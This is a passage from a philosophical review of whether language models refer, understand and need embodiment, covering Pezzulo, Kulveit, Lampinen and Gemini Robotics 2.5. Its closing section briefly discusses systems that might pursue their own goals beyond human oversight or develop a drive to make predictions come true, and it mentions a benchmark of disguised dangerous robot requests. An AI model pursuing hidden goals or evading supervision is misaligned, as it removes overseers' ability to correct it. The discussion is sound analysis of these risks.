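Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that LLMs can refer. On the theory of representation they adopt, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it. They take the idea of function from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, which explains why hearts exist. Function also makes error possible, since a state that is supposed to track edges in a visual scene can respond when there is no edge.

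LLMs easily meet the condition about information, because the text they learn from was written by people who dealt with the world. The condition about function is harder to meet, because the immediate task in pre-training is only to predict tokens. To meet it, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely chiefly on later training. If judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, training on their choices strengthens the internal states that help the model get facts right, so those states acquire the function of tracking facts. This assumes that the judges can recognise the truth; where they can't, training will favour states that track what the judges find convincing.

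Their argument about pre-training is more tentative. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network with limited capacity can often predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by storing sentences. They offer Othello-GPT as an example, but expect this to happen only in limited domains.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting the word "football" to stored images and kicking movements only connects one representation to another. This is an objection to theories that stop at such connections, but Pezzulo's also includes the consequences of action. Someone who squeezes a cup too hard breaks it and acts differently next time. This is the selection by results in the world that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. Unlike Pezzulo, they think human judgements of a model's answers can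 also provide it. They explicitly make no claim that LLMs understand anything, so their argument, if it succeeds, shows only that a model's words can refer even if the model has never acted.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops the idea that an LLM can join the chain of speakers linking a name to its bearer. If all Martha has ever heard about Barack Obama is a conspiracy theorist's false claim that he was born outside the United States, she is still talking about Obama when she repeats it. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who picks up a name this way must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark breaks the chain. Koch assumes that LLMs have no intentions, but argues that this intention is required only to keep usage continuous. Training does this for an LLM, because engineers build it to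 use words "in just the same way" as its training texts.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that phrase. People use words to apologise, to warn, or to describe a red ball in front of them, and Koch does not credit LLMs with the abilities these uses require. Green agrees that LLMs' words refer but gives a simpler reason. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" while respecting Swahili grammar, and the words still mean that the dog barks. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act. Dust that settled by chance in the shape of those letters would not contain words, because grammar had no part in producing the pattern. LLMs are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their output has its ordinary meaning. This is plausible, but it does little to show that LLMs understand their output, since the speaker in the Swahili example doesn't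 know that the sentence is about a dog.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that LLM output means anything. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that LLMs have none. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that she said something false, even though her words are true on one reading. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words because any string of letters could mean anything under some convention, and a speaker has to be following a particular one.

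Some of their reasons for denying that LLMs have intentions are weaker than others. They say, for example, that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. That is true only when the word enters the network. Later layers adjust each vector based on the surrounding words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière describe these vectors as context-sensitive.

A better argument uses an imaginary language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistics, a model would learn the same weights from either, so what it learns does not seem to depend on meaning. This extends the example of the half-turned Othello board to a whole language. But the half-turn works because the board is symmetrical, and the world is probably not symmetrical enough for English* to exist. People write that cups break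 when dropped because cups do break. Whatever "cup" meant in English* would have to fit everything that English speakers write about cups.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a case that favours explaining reference by an LLM's own intentions. An LLM can invent a name for something new and keep using it. The name cannot inherit its reference from human writing, but the LLM could give it one if it had beliefs and intentions of its own. On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a system has such states if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and it need not be conscious. Hattangadi and Schoubye would reject that standard, because they look for intentions in the process that produces the words. In their view, LLM output seems meaningful because readers attribute meaning to it, which is often useful. Even if they are right, this does not directly support Pezzulo's thesis, because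 intending to refer to an object, such as a bat, is different from being able to use it.

### Knowledge of the senses from language

If acting and perceiving matter, the gaps in an LLM's knowledge should be largest where words concern the body. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025) by comparing models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings from two large groups of people. Some scales covered qualities such as how pleasant a word is, while others covered how strongly people experience a thing through each sense or which parts of the body they use to act on it. Models agreed with people most on the scales that did not involve the senses or movement, less on the sensory scales, and least on the movement scales. Models also trained on images agreed more with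 people on visual features.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate the contributions of language and the senses to concepts. The study bears on the claim that learners who act develop better models, and its weak result for movement is what Pezzulo would predict. But it compares humans with machines that differ from them in many other ways, and ratings measure knowledge only indirectly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later experiment by Wu and colleagues, who found that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. If more text of the right kind narrows the gap, the gap doesn't show a fixed limit on learning from text. The improvement from images is stronger evidence for the importance of perception than of action, because other people took the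 pictures.

The role of sight can be studied within one species by comparing people blind from birth with sighted people. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. Yet both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also reasoned similarly about the colours of invented objects. Language had apparently given the blind participants a better understanding of why things have certain colours than of which colours they have.

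This is evidence against the idea that a concept is empty for anyone who lacks the relevant sense. It is weaker evidence against the claim that nobody acquires meaning without acting, because blind people have acted on the world all their lives. They can learn about colour by connecting what they hear to objects they have handled. *Language writ large* argues that LLMs, by contrast, lack sensorimotor grounding completely, so that every word is to them what "yellow" is to a person born blind.

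### What a recovered world model cannot settle

If a network trained only on text could predict what happens to cups as accurately as an experienced waiter, that would refute the claim that acquiring a world model requires acting, and seriously weaken the claim that learners who act acquire better ones. It would not refute the claim that action is part of meaning. Someone who holds that view can accept that the network represents cups, grips and breakages but deny that these representations mean anything to it, because it has never used them to handle a cup and loses nothing when one breaks. The same argument applies to Othello-GPT, which uses its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, not to win.

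That disagreement depends on whether conceptual role, or a function acquired in training, is enough for meaning. More probes will not settle it, since both sides can accept what the probes find. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a practical standard for deciding whether LLMs can serve as models of the human mind: if researchers cannot measure any difference between the concepts of a grounded model and those of a model trained on text, there is little reason to say that grounding matters. Anyone who defines meaning to include action has to reject that standard and then explain what difference the missing meaning makes.

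## Whether agents and robots remove the difference Pezzulo describes

Language models now run programs, search the web and control robots, so it is harder to call them passive. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) had already objected to the word in *Predictive Minds*, using Pezzulo's own theory to argue that LLMs are unusual active inference agents. They accepted that organisms learn by acting and that LLMs mostly did not, but they considered this difference less fundamental than Pezzulo did and thought it might soon mostly disappear.

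### Text as a way of acting

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a language model's output already has effects. A user may carry out a chatbot's plan, another program may take the output as input, or someone may post the text online. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat every token in a conversation as a tiny action and call passivity a matter of degree.

In their view, the LLMs of 2023 lacked a quick way to sense the results. An animal that moves feels what happened almost at once. An LLM's answers might influence what people write, and some of that writing might reach the training data of a later model, but developers trained a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways of closing the loop, listed here from the slowest to the fastest:

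1. A model's text goes online, and developers do not filter it out of the next model's training data.
2. Developers use conversations between the model and its users to fine-tune later versions.
3. The model's outputs and its users' responses update its weights continuously.

They expected companies to work on this for commercial reasons, because customers want models that adapt quickly and act independently.

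Besides being slow, learning from one's own text on the web makes it hard to distinguish what one did from what merely happened. Animals have to make this distinction, and Pezzulo and colleagues describe how brains do it in their 2026 paper. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends its sensory systems a copy of the command or a prediction of how the movement will feel, and those systems then tone down the expected sensations. But a web page usually carries no sign that an earlier version of the model wrote it. A restaurant guide affects which restaurants survive, and its next edition lists the survivors, but nobody thinks the guide perceives its own effects. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they require successive models to be similar enough for a later one to identify with an earlier one.

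Kulveit and colleagues also illustrate why quick feedback matters. Suppose you could see only through dozens of security cameras and had to work out which person on the screens was you. Knowing your hair colour would help, but waving a hand would help more. They conclude that tighter feedback loops will make models more self-aware. However, waving works because the picture changes immediately and in a way you chose. Text that resurfaces in a training set a year later has neither advantage.

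Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge another difference. People sense the world from one place at a time, whereas an LLM in training is like someone overhearing conversations that keep switching to other speakers in other years. If that listener hears "Heretics must die!", they can't tell whether the speaker is describing the Middle Ages, reading from a fantasy novel or playing a video game. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why LLMs hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. Faster feedback would not stop the hallucinations unless it also gave the model a more stable point of view.

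### Which loops now exist

Agents now routinely get feedback within a single task. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and changes the program. The result of one action shapes the next, as in an action-perception loop, but the model's weights normally stay the same, so the agent loses what it worked out when the task ends unless it saves notes.

Feedback also changes models during training. When developers train a model by trial and error and let it run code or search for information, the model's own choices determine much of what it learns from. In their 2026 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues define training as passive when the data are "externally selected and curated rather than actively gathered by the learning agent". By that definition, this kind of training is at least partly active, although people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

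What a model does after release can already affect later models, but slowly. The web contains a great deal of text written by models, and several companies train later models on their customers' conversations. Google DeepMind's partnership with the manufacturer Agile Robots is meant to do something similar for robots, using data from factory floors to improve later models. Continuous updating is still uncommon, and Pezzulo and colleagues listed continual learning among the unsolved challenges in July 2026.

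So Kulveit and colleagues were right about the direction of change, though much of it has come from loops inside training and inside single tasks, which they had treated as minimal versions of a full loop. Pre-training is still "passive", but not everything that goes into a current model is.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

If pre-training is passive, that may matter because an observer who never intervenes can fail to learn what causes what, as in the kitchen where nobody gripped a fragile cup hard. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether reading about past experiments could prepare a learner to carry out new ones, as a scientist does.

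They built a simple artificial world with five quantities, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern of influence changed in every round. An expert program first set each quantity in turn and observed the effects, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. In Pearl's notation, where do(A) means setting A to a chosen value, a round might look like this:

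do(A), do(B), do(C), do(D), do(E) → goal: raise E → do(B)

The learner trained only by imitating records of such rounds. D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the records. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act for itself in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E, and it earned close to the best possible reward. To check whether it was using a shortcut, such as repeating whichever move had produced the highest value of E, they compared its choices with four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations alone. The learner's choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched any of these.

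A harder version had ten quantities, and a cue showed which five mattered in each round. The learner experimented on exactly those five, even when that combination had never appeared in its training. It had learned a method of finding causes that it could apply to new ones.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. Chinchilla had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object was correct. It did this by changing a feature of one object and seeing whether that object then brought a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was only ever one of two features. Chinchilla could then solve rounds in which the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

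Explanations also helped when the training records were ambiguous. In one experiment, the correct object in these records always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so learners could not tell from the records which feature mattered. Some learners also had to predict sentences explaining the choice by shape. When the same object later no longer stood out in all three features, these learners tended to choose by shape. The explanations had supplied information missing from the records of actions, as a written report could in the kitchen example.

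Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper "do not become observational" just because we read the paper rather than write it. But reading about experiments does not replace doing them. In a follow-up test, the learner still had to intervene in each new world, because watching was not enough. A passively trained model can intervene once it has the means to act, as a coding agent does.

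This is strong evidence against the claim that a learner must act before it can learn how to discover causes. It does not refute the claim about performance. The artificial worlds were tiny compared with a real kitchen, and Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones. They cite evidence that active learning can be much more effective in humans, animals and machines.

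Di Paolo and colleagues defend embodiment differently. They argue that even if LLMs turned out to be genuine cognitive agents, their understanding would be grounded in the embodied experience of humans. These experiments involve a similar dependence, since an expert had to intervene before the learner could copy it. But a student who learns chemistry from a textbook also depends on people who worked in laboratories, and we don't usually deny that the student understands chemistry because of that.

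### A robot and a cup

The experiments above took place in simulations or in text. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model for physical robots. The model receives images and instructions in words and produces movements. Google DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026, less than fifteen weeks after *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the previous version on 30 July. That interval is much shorter than the yearly cycle that Kulveit and colleagues described, although a new version need not mean that developers retrained everything from scratch.

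Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins in the order the line required and placed them in containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the job took. If the figure is for single brackets and failures are independent, the robot would complete a set of ten without error only about two times in three.

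Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives results for individual tasks. The model took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for an earlier model. Success rates rose from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and from 0 to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid.

These results refute the general claim that a system built around language cannot connect words to objects and actions. The robot does more with the word "cup" than relate it to other words. It fails with the cup one time in four, but these failures don't clearly support Pezzulo, because weak hands, poor cameras or too little practice could each have caused them. The tests don't show whether a robot that had learned by exploring from the start would do better.

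The success rates also don't show how the model represents what a particular body can do. In Pezzulo's account, perception is largely a matter of detecting affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible for a particular body. A branch that one animal can climb may be useless to another. Yet Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes a single model that can control anything from a tabletop robot to a full humanoid. The model may have learned how affordances vary with the body, which an animal with only one body has less need to learn, or it may have learned a separate set of habits for each robot.

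### Late, brief and built on language

Pezzulo and colleagues discussed vision-language-action models in July 2026, and their complaint that developers put language first applies to the newer robots as well. The robot may explore for itself after pre-training, but typically for a much shorter period. Interaction therefore comes late, and everything else is built on language.

They contrast this with the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Even when researchers held a worm still, its neural activity went through the patterns that accompany crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The worm seems to have a built-in model of its own movements and little like a map of its surroundings. More complex animals added models of places, objects and other animals to this kind of movement model, and humans added words last.

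The factory trial fits the description of interaction as brief. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apollo 2's maker, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of further training brought large gains. He also said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. Some of that training may have consisted of human demonstrations, which Pezzulo would call passive, so the robot may have spent even less time learning from its own actions. But if so little practice is enough, the knowledge from passive training must have been very useful to a robot with hands, which is a difficulty for the view that the order of learning is decisive.

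Pezzulo and colleagues suspect that developers start with language partly because text is compact, plentiful and well suited to existing computers, while bodily experience is continuous and takes a lot of computation to process. This is a good reason to try starting with bodily experience, but it isn't evidence that starting with language will fail, and they don't claim it is.

Pezzulo's published position has become more cautious. In the 2024 article *Generating meaning*, he, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston called active engagement with the world essential to genuine understanding. Later that year, Clark and the other members of Di Paolo's group wrote that changing LLMs, or combining them with robots, might change their cognitive status. In 2025 Pezzulo, Parr and Friston considered whether sufficiently large and varied datasets would make agency unnecessary. In July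 2026 Pezzulo and colleagues wrote that one may reasonably ask whether the biological features they describe are "essential or merely incidental", and that it is unclear whether mostly passive training will reach a fundamental limit. They also allowed that active and passive learning might converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space.

The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because the 2024 claim is about understanding, while the 2026 question is mainly about what engineers need to build capable machines. But if passive training produced equally good models of causes, Pezzulo would lose one of his reasons for thinking that action is essential to understanding.

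### Three routes for AI, and who can oversee them

In their 2025 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues set out three ways to develop robots and other embodied AI. Developers can keep scaling up passive training, let systems learn by interacting with their environment, or have them learn together with people. The choice affects both how much the systems understand and how well people can supervise them.

Scaling up is the easiest option because the methods already exist, and it describes current robots fairly well. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that for many purposes it won't matter whether a robot that cleans a house "understands" anything. They worry that a system that learns only from human data cannot get beyond what humans know, although this limit does not apply to models that also learn by trial and error. They also suspect that such robots will cope badly with disorder, so people may have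 to redesign homes, factories and roads to suit them. The robots are already suited to jobs like picking brackets from bins in a fixed order.

Interactive learning could take a system past human knowledge, and it doesn't require a body. Pezzulo and colleagues imagine a digital sports coach that learns which advice works by tracking its athletes' performance. For robots, this kind of learning is slow and expensive, because parts wear out, motors respond late and real rooms are unpredictable. Interactive learning also gives people fewer opportunities for oversight, because developers cannot inspect a system's experience in advance as they can a fixed dataset. The system might also pursue its own goals by strategies that nobody can follow. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that current models are already hard to interpret, so the difference in interpretability is one of degree.

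Kulveit and colleagues raise a related worry, also based on active inference. An active inference agent acts to make its predictions come true, so they expect a model with a closed loop to develop a drive to do the same, even if nobody designs it to. They derive this from the theory, not from an experiment. Pre-training gives little reason to expect such a drive, because the model cannot change the text it is predicting. The worry is stronger for trial-and-error training, where success depends on the effects of the model's actions. If Pezzulo is right about grounding, this kind of training would bring a model closer to understanding but also make it harder to supervise.

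He hopes that learning with people can ease this conflict. A footballer learns to pass while teammates learn to receive, and similarly, a robot that developed among people might come to share their picture of the world and their norms. Pezzulo and colleagues call this a largely unexplored hypothesis and accept that it might leave a system without some superhuman abilities. They warn that a chatbot's fluency can make people believe they share an understanding with it when they don't. In 2026 they added that human concern for others rests on bodily feeling and attachment, and they asked whether engineers can add anything comparable late in development or must build it in from the start. They also want robots to move legibly, so that a person can tell when a robot is about to hand them a cup.

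However, a system could share people's picture of the world without sharing their goals. A con artist, for example, understands his victim's beliefs and feelings well and exploits them. Learning with people would help with alignment only if the system came to care about the norms as well as predict them. Pezzulo and colleagues don't yet explain how training would make it care.

Developers have also made progress on one part of the problem by other means. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released a test of hundreds of dangerous requests to robots, disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that another of the company's models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. But refusing a disguised order is a much narrower skill than noticing, unprompted, that a colleague is about to catch a hand in the machinery.
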